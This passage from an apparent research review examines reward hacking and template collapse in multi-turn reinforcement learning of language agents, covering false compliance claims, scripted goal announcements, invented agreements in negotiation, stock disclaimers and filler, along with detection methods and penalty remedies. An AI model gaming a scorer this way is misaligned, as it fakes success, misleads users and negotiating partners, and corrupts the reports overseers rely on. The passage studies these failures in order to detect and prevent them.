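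The claims of success also weakened the training signal. By step 600, all eight answers to a question received full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the model could learn almost nothing from comparing answers within those groups.

The second policy, which wrote out formulas, was first trained on answers it wrote itself, with the larger model supplying probabilities for each next token. The first policy had imitated the larger model's finished answers. The keyword search flagged only 1.7% of the second policy's answers, and regrading lowered its score only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's finished answers contained some claims of compliance, which the first policy copied and reinforcement learning then made more common.

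Removing the instruction to maximize the score didn't solve the problem. In another run, the larger model was told only to write a complete answer using the rubric. The policy that imitated it gradually adopted a different script during reinforcement learning, writing instructions for an answer instead of the answer. One reply about solid-state drives contained instructions to "provide a quantitative example" and to discuss performance, and it earned 30 out of 30 points. By step 896, a search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of replies, and the average score fell from 0.677 to 0.362 under stricter grading. The search can also flag sound practical advice, so the drop in score is better evidence than the count.

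Negotiation invites a version of this that is closer to ordinary dialogue. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, trained agents to pursue private goals in conversation, with a judge estimating after each reply how close the agent was to its goal. They gave their human annotators a checklist of suspicious patterns:

- unnatural strings such as "##100% GOAL completion##"
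- repeated phrases such as "task completed"
- exaggerated praise for the conversation
- an announcement that the goal has been achieved, with no content to support it
- a claim at the outset that both sides already agree
- a closing summary of an agreement that nobody made

This is a guide for annotators, and the check found no evidence of such hacking in the trained agent. But the appendix describes the list as covering typical cases from the team's experiments, so at least some of the patterns probably appeared in them. Three annotators who didn't know which method had produced each conversation preferred the agent to rival methods on goals, relationships and material benefits, so its gains were probably not just an artifact of the judge. Annotators using the checklist could still miss scripted content that isn't on it.

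The false summary is the most worrying item because it can mislead the partner as well as the judge. Suppose a buyer offers $450, the seller says she will think about it, and the buyer replies, "Great, so we've agreed on $450." A hurried judge may record a deal. A user simulator that tends to agree may also accept the claim, and the transcript then contains a real agreement.

### When reuse is legitimate

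Developers sometimes want an agent to reuse wording. A counselling agent, for example, might give the same two sentences, with a crisis line number, whenever a client mentions suicide. Clinicians may have approved that wording, and a policy that rephrased it each time could get something wrong. The reply isn't scripted content as defined at the start of this section, because its use depends on what the client said.

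Suppose that 50 of 1,000 clients mention suicide. An agent that gives the crisis wording to those 50 and a few doubtful cases is working correctly. If training leads it to give the wording to 900 clients, it does so almost regardless of what they say, and a client worried about an exam gets a crisis number. The wording is the same either way, so a developer has to check when the agent uses it.

A checklist reward can push an agent toward scripted content. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% rewards it for being correct or for leaving something out. Safety items carry 8.4% of the weight. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites a typical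 one from that work, which checks whether the response tells the user to consult a healthcare provider before acting. A policy can satisfy many such items by ending every answer with the same disclaimer, whether or not it has assessed the risk. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a plausible route to reward, since their analysis is correlational and doesn't isolate the effect of disclaimers.

A polite greeting is a harder case for the definition. An agent that opens every conversation with "Hello, how can I help?" reuses the phrase whatever its partner said, so the greeting is scripted. But it takes only a second to read and most people expect it, and a scripted phrase isn't necessarily a hack. The greeting becomes one if it spreads because it raises the score while an independent measure stays flat, though even then the harm is slight. It becomes a nuisance when it takes the place of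 a useful reply, as when the agent greets a client again in the middle of an upsetting story.

Whether a closing or summary is appropriate also depends on the conversation. Han and colleagues expect a helpfulness scorer to accept a "bye" when the user is ready to leave and to mark down repeated ones. "We've agreed on $450" is useful only if both sides have in fact agreed. The stricter judge prompt in *OPD Before RL* similarly withholds credit for unsupported claims, but it instructs the judge not to penalize headings, summaries or finished step-by-step work, and not to let one boastful sentence cancel real content elsewhere in the answer. A penalty on every familiar phrase would discourage the crisis wording as well as the boasts.

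### Repetition within one conversation and across many

Repetition within a single conversation is easy to detect. Anyone who reads the gibberish transcript notices the string of goodbyes, and a program could count them. But including the repetition in a reward model's input doesn't guarantee a lower score. Meta's reward model often received earlier goodbyes as part of its input, but it had learned to predict hearts and hadn't been trained to penalize repetition. Gandhi and colleagues' small judge also rewarded replies that copied recent turns word for word.

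Reuse across conversations is harder to catch because, as with the counsellor's "Okay", each use may look fine on its own. The training objective averages separate scores and doesn't compare replies from different conversations. If the sentence "That sounds really hard" adds 0.1 to the score wherever it appears, the thousandth use adds as much as the first.

A client who sees the same counselling agent every week will notice by the third session that it always opens with the same expression of sympathy, and may reasonably conclude that it isn't responding to them. Someone who visits only once won't notice the repetition.

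A scorer can catch stock phrases if it sees many replies at once. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) used GPT-4o to read batches of replies from trained models and rate them from 0 to 1 for odd text and for templates, including repeated openings and closings. Among the Llama models it found only mild habits, such as opening with "Certainly" and closing with an offer of more information. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, opened nearly every reply with "Unfortunately", usually followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and then changed direction with "However". Many of these replies were truthful, so a check for honesty alone would have passed them.

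A batch of replies also has to include what the agent's conversation partners said. Fifty replies with the same crisis wording would look scripted to a reader who couldn't see that all fifty clients had mentioned suicide.

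## Template collapse: when the text stops depending on the input

A dialogue model that gives the same reply to many different messages may have learned to do so without any reward favoring that reply. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, observed that models trained only to imitate human conversations tended to answer "I don't know" whatever the message.

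Reinforcement learning can also produce templates that no reward favors. The best evidence comes from the reasoning that agents write before acting in games and problem-solving tasks, not from replies to people. Apart from a small penalty for bad formatting, the reward in these experiments depended on the agents' moves and answers, so the wording of the reasoning was not directly rewarded.

### The Echo Trap

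*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen models on four tasks. Three take several turns: Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them; Frozen Lake, a walk across slippery ice; and WebShop, a simulated online store. The fourth, Bandit, takes one turn, in which the agent chooses between two slot machine arms knowing only their names. In one version, the Phoenix arm always gives a reward of 0.15, while the Dragon arm gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise.

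Before training, the model wrote varied guesses about what the two arms' names implied. By step 150, it wrote near-copies of "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon" and gave no reason. Wang and colleagues call this the "Echo Trap". In their account, the policy trains on its own output, so phrasing that happens to accompany reward becomes more common until little else is left.

The reward favored choosing Dragon, which scores higher on average, but nothing in the reward depended on that particular sentence. The examples also all involve the same two arms. Because the input barely varies, Bandit is a poor test of whether the agent's reasoning depends on it.

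On Bandit and Sokoban, performance improved at first and then collapsed. Wang and colleagues looked for warning signs in three quantities:

- **Reward variance.** The spread of rewards among attempts at the same problem often shrank early. On Frozen Lake, under an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), it dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. On Sokoban both fell together near step 10, which gave no warning.
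- **Entropy.** This measures how unpredictable the policy's text is. It declined steadily in a healthy run, while sudden rises or erratic swings often accompanied collapse. But *RAGEN* also lists a drop in entropy as a mark of the Echo Trap, so a fall can mean either learning or collapse.
- **Gradient spikes.** The gradient determines the size and direction of each update. It spiked at step 170 on Bandit, 110 on Sokoban and 90 on Frozen Lake, and runs seldom recovered afterwards.

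The reasoning also got shorter, shrinking from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps on Sokoban. An agent trained without reasoning solved 20.7% of the puzzles, compared with 21.5% for one trained with it, so the reasoning contributed little. In one game the agent misdescribed the box's position and its own actions, but still pushed the box onto the target and collected the reward. Rewarding the outcome can't discourage empty reasoning if the agent can make the right moves anyway.

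### Varied wording that carries no information

Entropy can't show whether text responds to its input. The quantity that does is mutual information:

$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the input and $Z$ is the text. $H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$ is the entropy of the text over all inputs, in bits. $H(Z \mid X)$ is the average entropy that remains once the input is known. The difference, $H(Z) - H(Z \mid X)$, is the amount of information the text contains about the input.

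Suppose a counselling agent receives one of four equally likely messages, about a lost job, a failed exam, a breakup or a bad night's sleep. It has four phrasings to choose from for its reply.

| What the agent does | $H(Z)$ | $H(Z \mid X)$ | $I(X;Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each message its own phrasing | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Picks any phrasing at random for every message | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
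| Gives every message the same phrasing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Developers usually monitor something close to $H(Z \mid X)$, the variety among replies to the same input, and treat a low value as a sign of collapse. That monitor would pass the agent that picks at random and flag the one that fits its phrasing to the message. $H(Z)$ can't distinguish these two agents, because both score 2 bits, but it does expose the agent with a single phrase.

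Dialogue researchers had already seen the random case. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) points out that a system can vary its replies without making them informative, and gives "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I haven't the foggiest" as examples.

Partial collapse also removes most of the mutual information between the message and the agent's phrasing. If the agent fits its phrasing to the message half the time and picks at random otherwise, mutual information falls from 2 bits to 0.45.

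### Measuring the collapse

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) named the combination of high $H(Z \mid X)$ and low $I(X;Z)$ template collapse. They reused the Sokoban, Frozen Lake and WebShop environments and added four more: MetaMathQA (mathematics questions), Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic), SearchQA (answering questions by searching) and DeepCoder (programming). In the main experiments, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for up to 400 steps, usually with 16 attempts at each of eight problems per step.

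Computing mutual information exactly is impractical for long texts, so the team used a matching test. For each piece of reasoning, the test computes the probability the policy assigns to that text given its own input and given every other input in the batch. The text is matched if its own input gives it the highest probability. Reasoning that ignores the input is matched only by chance, 12.5% of the time with eight inputs and 1.6% with 64. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) describes the same intuition for chatbots. "I don't know" can answer any question, so it is hard to guess the question from it.

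In runs without a remedy, matching accuracy fell before the success rate did, while the entropy of the reasoning for each input stayed high. Text from runs with low mutual information also kept the required format almost perfectly, so a format check wouldn't have caught the problem.

The collapse was not always complete. In one Sokoban run without a remedy, 54% of the texts still matched their inputs at the step where success peaked. That is far above chance for a batch of eight, so *RAGEN-2*'s term "input-agnostic" is too strong for the reasoning at that point.

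Across runs with different settings, the best version of the mutual information measure had a rank correlation of 0.39 with success, while the correlations for the entropy measures ranged from −0.11 to −0.14. Mutual information is therefore the better monitor, but it leaves most of the variation in success unexplained.

Wang and colleagues also report that reasoning got shorter in all eight runs they checked for length, and they treat this as a visible sign of collapse. The sign seems weak, because reasoning got shorter in Sokoban both with and without their remedy, and an agent may need fewer words once it has learned a task.

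### The signal-to-noise explanation

*RAGEN-2* traces template collapse to problems on which every attempt earns nearly the same reward. The reward then gives the update almost no direction. What remains is regularization, the terms that act on the policy regardless of reward: the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which pays for varied wording. Wang and colleagues show that the part of the gradient that comes from the task obeys

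$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x) \rVert \le C\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid X = x)}$$

where $R$ is the reward for an attempt at problem $x$ and $C$ depends on how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. When they sorted problems by reward variance, the task gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient from regularization stayed flat. On low-variance problems, then, updates mostly push toward wording that is varied and fluent but has no connection to the particular puzzle.

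To test this, the team trained four Sokoban runs. At every step, each run used only a quarter of the problems, ranked by reward variance.

| Reward variance of the problems used | Success | Mutual information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The highest-variance and lowest-variance runs have similar entropy but clearly different success and mutual information. The difference in success would be expected even if the agent's wording didn't change, because an agent can learn little from problems on which all its attempts score alike. The fall in mutual information is therefore better evidence for the explanation.

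The role of regularization is less certain. The reference model's reasoning presumably depends on the puzzle, and *RAGEN-2* itself proves that a policy sufficiently close to its reference has nearly the same mutual information. The KL penalty should therefore preserve the link between the reasoning and the input. In one comparison, KL and entropy regularization each kept the mutual information measure stable while it fell sharply in the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that regularization erases the link. Random noise in the rewards could be weakening the link more than regularization does, especially under GRPO, which magnifies the noise when it divides by a small standard deviation.

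### Training only on informative problems

The proposed remedy is to skip low-variance problems. At each step, the program ranks the problems by reward variance and keeps just enough of the top ones to account for 90% of the total. Suppose eight problems have variances of 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0. The total is 10 and the top three add up to 9, so the update uses only those three. In one Sokoban experiment, the filter kept an average of 3.2 problems out of eight.

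*RAGEN* had already tried a simpler version that kept a fixed share of problems. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping 75% extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. The table shows the newer filter's effect on peak success rates, in percent. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO.

| Algorithm | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
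| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |

Most of the large gains are on Sokoban, where the filter also cut the time per training step by 26% to 41% because fewer problems entered the update. The filter hurt GRPO on Frozen Lake, where reward variance differed little between problems, so it discarded useful data. It also stopped helping on Frozen Lake when the ice was so slippery that most rewards depended on luck, because high variance then no longer indicated a useful problem.

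Success didn't always rise with mutual information. An alternative filter kept every Sokoban problem but only the best and worst attempts at each. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, but the mutual information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20. Filtering by length produced a matching accuracy of 91%, the highest in its set of experiments, but success stayed near the baseline and training later collapsed. So the filter's gains in success can't all come from preventing templates.

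Removing problems that give no training signal may not be enough, either. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained a Sokoban agent with DAPO, which discards groups whose attempts all earn the same reward, and performance still declined. Training went better when they mixed in an equal number of smaller puzzles that the agent had to solve within two moves of the shortest solution. Their result concerns performance, so it doesn't establish that templates caused the decline.

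### Telling a rewarded template from an unrewarded one

A dialogue agent's transcripts may not show whether a template spread because it raised the reward or because the training signal was weak. Comparing proxy rewards for different replies to the same message can distinguish the two, since replies that use the template score higher only in the first case. The stock goodbyes learned from users' hearts presumably had this advantage.

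A developer could test this on a sentence such as "That sounds really hard" by deleting it from some replies, inserting it into others, and scoring both versions of each. This is cleaner than comparing sampled replies with and without the sentence, since those may differ in other ways. If the sentence adds 0.1 to the proxy reward on average and human raters see no improvement, the policy is hacking the reward. If the raters prefer the replies with the sentence, the higher reward is justified. If the sentence doesn't change the score, the developer should check whether rewards within each group are nearly equal and whether mutual information has fallen. Both together would suggest a weak signal.

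The test should cover several points in training, because a rewarded template can weaken the signal once every reply contains it. In *OPD Before RL*, a developer who checked only the end of the run, after claims of success had spread, would find no reward variance in many groups and might miss the cause.

The checkpoint from before reinforcement learning needs the same check, because it may already use the template. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that, before any reward training, one model lost 62% of its output diversity while learning from example responses, and a related model lost 38%.

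In *SuperHF* (2023), a language model trained without a KL penalty began producing very similar completions just as its reward peaked. The reward probably favored a template, though only rescoring edited completions would confirm that the shared wording earned it. Ordinary output may also collapse in a way that entropy can detect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that training summarizers on human feedback reduced variety both among summaries of the same text and across summaries of different texts.

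Neither *RAGEN* nor *RAGEN-2* measured replies to people, so their results may not carry over to dialogue. A dialogue scorer usually reads the reply itself, so the reward directly affects how the reply is worded. The closer parallel is any private reasoning the agent writes before replying.

The matching test could also mislead in conversation. An agent could pass it easily by repeating the user's last message, or by saying "I'm sorry to hear about your" and adding a noun from the message. Mutual information measures how much a reply depends on the message, but not whether it is a good answer. An agent that correctly gave many clients the same approved crisis wording would get a low score for those replies.

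## Why training over several turns invites these shortcuts

A policy can learn to hack its reward from single replies, as Meta's chatbot did with its goodbyes. The argument that training over several turns makes this worse has five premises:

1. Scorers give credit for surface features, such as length or a stock phrase.
2. Those features are easier to produce than real success, so a policy finds them first.
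3. If every turn earns a reward, the rewards add up, and longer conversations earn more.
4. If the whole conversation earns one score, every word in it shares that score, including the filler.
5. The policy's own words enter the conversation history, where they affect the partner's next message and the scores of later replies.

### How surface features get into a scorer

Pang and colleagues name three causes: mislabeled data, coincidental patterns in correctly labeled data, and behavior the data don't cover. Their invalid Sudoku grids ending in 7 were an example of mislabeled data.

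Machine translation models have exploited coincidental patterns in the data used to train their scorer. Experts had marked the errors in a set of translations from Chinese to English, and a scorer learned to predict which words were free of errors. The experts had found no fault with 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."), and a translation model trained against this scorer put an ellipsis in more than three quarters of its translations. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, never passed 21.0, compared with 23.1 for a model trained only to imitate. In another run, the policy overused "conduct", a rare word that the experts had marked as correct about 95% of the time. Despite a KL penalty, it put the scripted phrase "been able to conduct" in sentences about the Zika virus, a missing Turkish attaché and a school sports day.

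Gaps in a classifier's training data can do as much damage. Pang and colleagues trained a summarizer against a classifier that checked whether a summary was faithful to its source articles. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data was seven tokens long, so the classifier had not learned how to score shorter ones. After training, more than 90% of the summarizer's outputs were one or two tokens long.

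Of the causes of these shortcuts, gaps in the reward model's training data are probably the one that several turns worsen most. A reward model usually learns from conversations that people or earlier models wrote. By the fourth turn, a policy with a strong habit has produced a history unlike any of them. A scorer can fail on such unfamiliar text, as BLEURT, a learned translation metric, did with repetition. Only 0.02% of the translations used to train BLEURT were highly repetitive, meaning that over 40% of their three-word sequences were repeats. When Pang and colleagues used it as a reward, it gave highly repetitive translations of long sentences an average score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for mostly unrepetitive ones. The translations became more repetitive as training went on.

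### Why the easy reward comes first

Suppose a policy solves the user's problem in 2% of its conversations and uses a rewarded stock phrase in 25%. A group of eight sampled conversations then has a 15% chance of including at least one success and a 90% chance of including the phrase at least once. Most groups therefore provide a training signal about the phrase but none about success. If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a small bonus for the phrase counts as much in those groups as a full point would.

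Longer tasks widen this gap. If a task succeeds only when every turn goes right, and each turn goes right 80% of the time, the success rate is 33% over five turns and 11% over ten. The stock phrase still takes only one turn. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because an agent can often recover from a bad turn.

He, Qu and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *FrameThinker* while training a model to answer multiple-choice questions about videos. The model sees a few frames, then requests more over several turns before it answers. It received 1 point for a correct answer. In one experiment, it also received 0.2 for looking up the frame number at a given time, whether or not its answer was right. In one example, it looked up the same time three times, filled its reasoning with phrases such as "I need to first understand the question", and then picked an answer. The paper's explanation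 is that the bonus was certain and immediate, while a correct answer took several steps and might not come. That explains the first lookup but not the other two, because the bonus was a fixed amount per question.

An easy reward can also make episodes shorter. When He and colleagues rewarded the model for correct formatting, it soon stopped requesting frames and answered straight away, because each request risked a formatting error that would lose it the reward.

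### Rewards that add up

Suppose agents earn 1 point for solving the user's problem and 0.05 points for each well-formed turn. One agent tries to help, and another only keeps the conversation going.

| Agent | Turns | Success rate | Reward from success | Reward from turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to help | 5 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Keeps talking | 20 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

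Training would favor the agent that never helps anyone. In general, let each turn pay $b$ and success pay $S$. The helpful agent takes $n$ turns and succeeds with probability $p$, while the talker takes $N$ turns and succeeds with probability $q$. The talker earns more whenever

$$b\,(N-n) > (p-q)\,S$$

In the example, the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 0.20. The helpful agent would have to succeed more than 75% of the time to earn the higher reward, and few policies succeed that often early in training, when their habits form. A developer could instead cut the reward per turn to below about 0.013 or limit conversations to eight turns.

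Averaging the turn rewards removes this incentive, since the talker then earns 0.05 no matter how long it talks. But a policy that can end the conversation may learn to stop after its best reply, because any weaker reply would lower the average.

He and colleagues directly tested a reward for extra turns. They gave the model 0.2 for each turn before the final answer, up to 0.6. The average number of turns first rose to more than three, then suddenly collapsed around step 270. The model's reasoning shrank to a copy of its next action, followed by a random answer.

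They then gave the bonus only when the final answer was correct, so that an agent that merely kept going would earn nothing. The number of turns rose again, and training collapsed even earlier, around step 170. The condition still left an incentive to take more turns, because a correct answer earned 1.2 after one request for frames and 1.6 after three. A policy that went from one request to three could therefore lose a quarter of its correct answers and still earn the same reward.

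The inequality explains why the episodes grew but not why training collapsed. A policy that optimized only for the bonus would have settled at three extra turns, but this one lost both the bonus and its accuracy. He and colleagues blame the general instability of training over many turns, which they think the bonus made worse. They had also left out the KL penalty, which might have kept the reasoning intelligible for longer.

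### One score for the whole conversation

Many developers score only the outcome instead of rewarding each turn. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) trains a model for social conversation by having it talk with copies of itself. It builds on a method that gives each rollout one reward at the end and applies the resulting advantage to every token in every turn. *A²TGPO* (2026), which trains agents that use tools, argues that such a reward carries little information about the value of any single turn.

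Suppose a customer service agent solves the problem in two of four conversations. The successful conversations get an advantage of +0.5 and the others −0.5. If "Thanks for sharing that" appears in both successes and one failure, the update makes the phrase more likely, even though it didn't help solve the problem.

In the next group, the phrase may appear mostly in failures and become less likely again. If it has no connection with success, these gains and losses cancel out on average. Shared credit alone therefore makes filler more or less common at random, and a steady increase requires some link between filler and success. Length could create that link, since a longer conversation has more chances to reach its goal and more room for filler. Shared credit then can't keep the useful turns and drop the rest.

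Training over several turns can make agents better at whole tasks while making their individual steps worse. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write code and to play Frozen Lake, rewarding only the final result. On the coding tasks, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 during training, while the average quality of single steps, measured by the share of tests the code passed, fell by 0.097. The team also compared the original and trained models' next steps in identical situations. The trained model did better in only 46.8% of coding situations and 42.8% of Frozen Lake situations.

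The trained model's strength was recovering from mistakes. After the team inserted a wrong step, it chose the better next step about two thirds of the time. It went on to finish 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original model. When the team allowed only a few turns, its advantage shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed.

The agent did solve tasks more often, so this isn't reward hacking. A rough first draft can be sensible when the agent can run tests without penalty. But a customer who has to correct the agent twice may give up before it recovers, and a simulated score for the final outcome won't measure the customer's annoyance. Zhu and colleagues reduced the decline in step quality by varying the number of turns allowed during training, which also improved results across different turn limits.

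Other methods divide the credit between turns. *UserRL* (2025) compares several, including one that gives every turn the same constant reward and one, called reward-to-go, that credits each turn with the discounted rewards that follow it. If the agent earns its only reward by solving the user's problem in the third of five turns, reward-to-go gives no credit to the goodbyes in turns four and five but still credits any filler in the first two. *A²TGPO* measures how much each turn raises the policy's probability of the correct answer. Filler should score close to zero on this measure, but a counselling session has no correct answer. Yu and colleagues avoided the need for one by having a judge divide the credit among the utterances.

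### The policy's own words in the history

In multi-turn training, a policy responds to a conversation it has partly written. A false claim of agreement can lead the partner to agree. A habit can also reinforce itself, because language models tend to continue patterns already in the text.

This could also weaken the KL penalty. In the earlier example, using a stock opening in 60% of replies added about 2.1 nats of KL divergence, because the reference model rarely used it. But the penalty compares the two models on the same history. If three earlier replies opened with "Okay", the reference model might itself open the fourth that way 40% of the time. Using "Okay" 60% of the time would then add only about 0.08 nats. The 40% figure is invented, but repeated openings probably do lower the divergence.

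Wang and colleagues, who warned about simulators that are easy to please, analyzed how such changes in the history affect reward. They first compared a trained policy with the one that wrote its fixed training logs. If the two differ by $\varepsilon_i$ on average in how they choose the reply at turn $i$, counting from zero, then over $H$ turns their expected total rewards differ by at most

$$R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

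where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one turn. A difference at the first turn counts $H$ times, because it alters the history for every later turn. If $\varepsilon$ is the same throughout, the sum is $10\varepsilon$ for four turns and $36\varepsilon$ for eight, so doubling the length more than triples the possible gap. A simulator that differs from real users leads to a bound of the same form.

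These are worst cases, and the quadratic growth depends on every turn receiving a reward. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues gave a reward only at the end of each conversation. The same derivation then gives a sum without the factor $H-i$, and that sum grows only in proportion to the number of turns.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to help users edit documents and solve math problems in conversations of up to seven rounds. One version was trained on fixed logs, and the others were trained on conversations with a simulator. The simulator was either a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model following a prompt or the same model after further training on example conversations.

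| Training | Editing: BLEU | Editing: tokens | Math: accuracy | Math: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 2,470 | 82.3% | 1,760 |
| Fixed logs | 33.8 | 3,090 | 85.0% | 1,630 |
| Prompted simulator | 26.1 | 4,000 | 89.3% | 1,970 |
| Further-trained simulator | 34.6 | 2,270 | 91.5% | 1,860 |

The editing results with the prompted simulator most closely resemble the length shortcut. After only 20 training steps, the policy wrote 62% more than the untrained model, and its documents were worse. BLEU was both the training reward and the test score, so the drop most likely came from the change of conversation partner. The simulator could see the finished target document. If it revealed parts of that document, the policy could have learned to rely on hints that a more careful partner wouldn't provide. Wang and colleagues write that interactive training consistently beat training on fixed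 logs, but here it did so only with the further-trained simulator.

They call that simulator aligned with human behavior, but its example conversations came from a larger Qwen model playing the user, and the same model played the user in the final test. The results therefore show that a policy does better when its training partner resembles its test partner, but not that either partner resembles a person.

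### The case for scoring whole conversations

The bound for fixed logs also supports multi-turn training, since a policy that never continues its own conversations can't learn to repair them. Several researchers go further and blame next-turn rewards for much of what is wrong with chatbots.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) proposes collecting preferences between complete conversations. When a user asks a vague question, a rater who sees only the next reply may prefer a direct answer over a request for details, but the rest of the conversation may show that the request led to a much better answer. Likewise, a high opening price in a sale can look like a mistake until the rater knows the final price.

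Shani and colleagues trained small models to teach a simulated student, with Gemini Ultra standing in for human raters. They compared ordinary training on single replies with a version that differed mainly in learning from whole conversations. Gemini preferred the whole-conversation version in 55% of comparisons for a model with 770 million parameters and 82% for one with 3 billion. Another method, which repeatedly compares pairs of the policy's own latest conversations, beat single-reply training in 72% and 95% of comparisons, respectively. But Gemini also supplied the preferences used in training, and the researchers say their goal was to match them, so the experiment can't show whether the policies were exploiting those preferences.

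Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, keep a separate reward for each reply but base it on what happens next. A simulator continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reply earns the expected score of the whole exchange:

$$R^{*} = \text{task score} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{judge's score}$$

The task score compares the finished work with a reference solution, the judge rates qualities such as engagement, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily length is penalized. A clarifying question can now earn a high reward if it leads to a better document. Because each reply has its own reward, filler doesn't automatically earn reward from a later success. The length penalty can still be exploited, because it stops growing once it reaches 1, and further tokens add nothing to it.

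Conversations got shorter with this reward. On document editing, one version of the trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from 2,490 tokens per conversation to 2,000, and its BLEU score rose from 32.2 to 36.8. On mathematics problems it went from 3,400 tokens to 2,370, and accuracy rose from 11% to 16.5%. The length penalty was only part of the reason. When Wu and colleagues applied the same kinds of reward only to the immediate reply, the editing conversations were longer and the documents worse.

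They also had 201 people write documents with an AI assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model, and people spent 10.4% less time. This is the best evidence that rewards covering several turns can improve conversations, because these people had no part in the training reward. But the benefit may depend on the details. When Wang and colleagues reproduced the version that learns from pre-generated conversations, using their Gemma model, math accuracy didn't change and BLEU rose by less than a point.

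Neither Meta's reward model nor BLEURT had learned to penalize repetition, although a scorer that sees the whole conversation should be able to, as Baldo and colleagues suggested before their multi-turn test.

### How much the extra turns matter

Single-turn training is enough to produce both shortcuts. Singhal and colleagues' policies learned to write longer answers with single-turn training, and in the table above, even training on fixed logs lengthened the editing replies by a quarter. Baldo and colleagues found some of the same scripted habits in their counsellor whether they trained it on single replies or on conversations.

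That comparison probably understates the danger of several turns. The counsellor's reward was an average over at most four replies, so the counsellor couldn't earn more by prolonging a session. Multi-turn training did the clearest damage in the video experiments, where extra turns earned extra reward, and in the editing experiment with the prompted simulator. *CollabLLM* also used several turns, but it penalized length and gave each reply its own reward, and its conversations became shorter. The number of turns therefore seems to matter less than how the rewards are combined and how closely the simulated partner resembles a real one.

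## Penalty terms for length and repetition

The most direct remedy for padding or repetition is to make it cost something. A penalty term can lower the reward by subtraction or by multiplication:

$$R_{\text{sub}} = r - \lambda c, \qquad R_{\text{mult}} = r\,m$$

Here $r$ is the proxy reward before the penalty, and $c$ measures the penalized behavior, for example by counting words or repeated sentences. The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of $c$. The multiplier $m$ is 1 for an acceptable reply and falls toward 0 as the behavior worsens.

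Subtracting a penalty lowers the reward for a good reply and a bad one by the same amount. A penalty of 0.2 reduces rewards of 1.0 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.1. Multiplying them by 0.8 instead gives 0.8 and 0.24, so the better reply loses more. Some role-play systems are even harsher and use only the lowest of several scores as the reward.

A multiplicative penalty also requires a score with a meaningful zero. If a padded reply has a reward of −1, multiplying by 0.8 raises it to −0.8, so the penalty becomes a bonus. Raw reward-model scores can easily be negative, so developers have to rescale them before applying the penalty.

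Penalties against dull and repetitive replies go back to some of the earliest work on training neural chatbots by reinforcement learning. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, had two chatbots talk to each other. A message lost reward if it was likely to draw a stock answer such as "I don't know what you are talking about". A second part of the reward discouraged an agent from repeating itself:

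$$-\log \cos(h_i, h_{i+1})$$

where $h_i$ and $h_{i+1}$ are the model's numerical representations of two successive turns by the same agent. Two nearly identical turns, with a cosine of 0.95, earn 0.05, while turns with a cosine of 0.5 earn 0.69. An agent could raise this part by changing the subject at every turn, so a third part rewarded relevance to the conversation so far.

### How large a length penalty has to be

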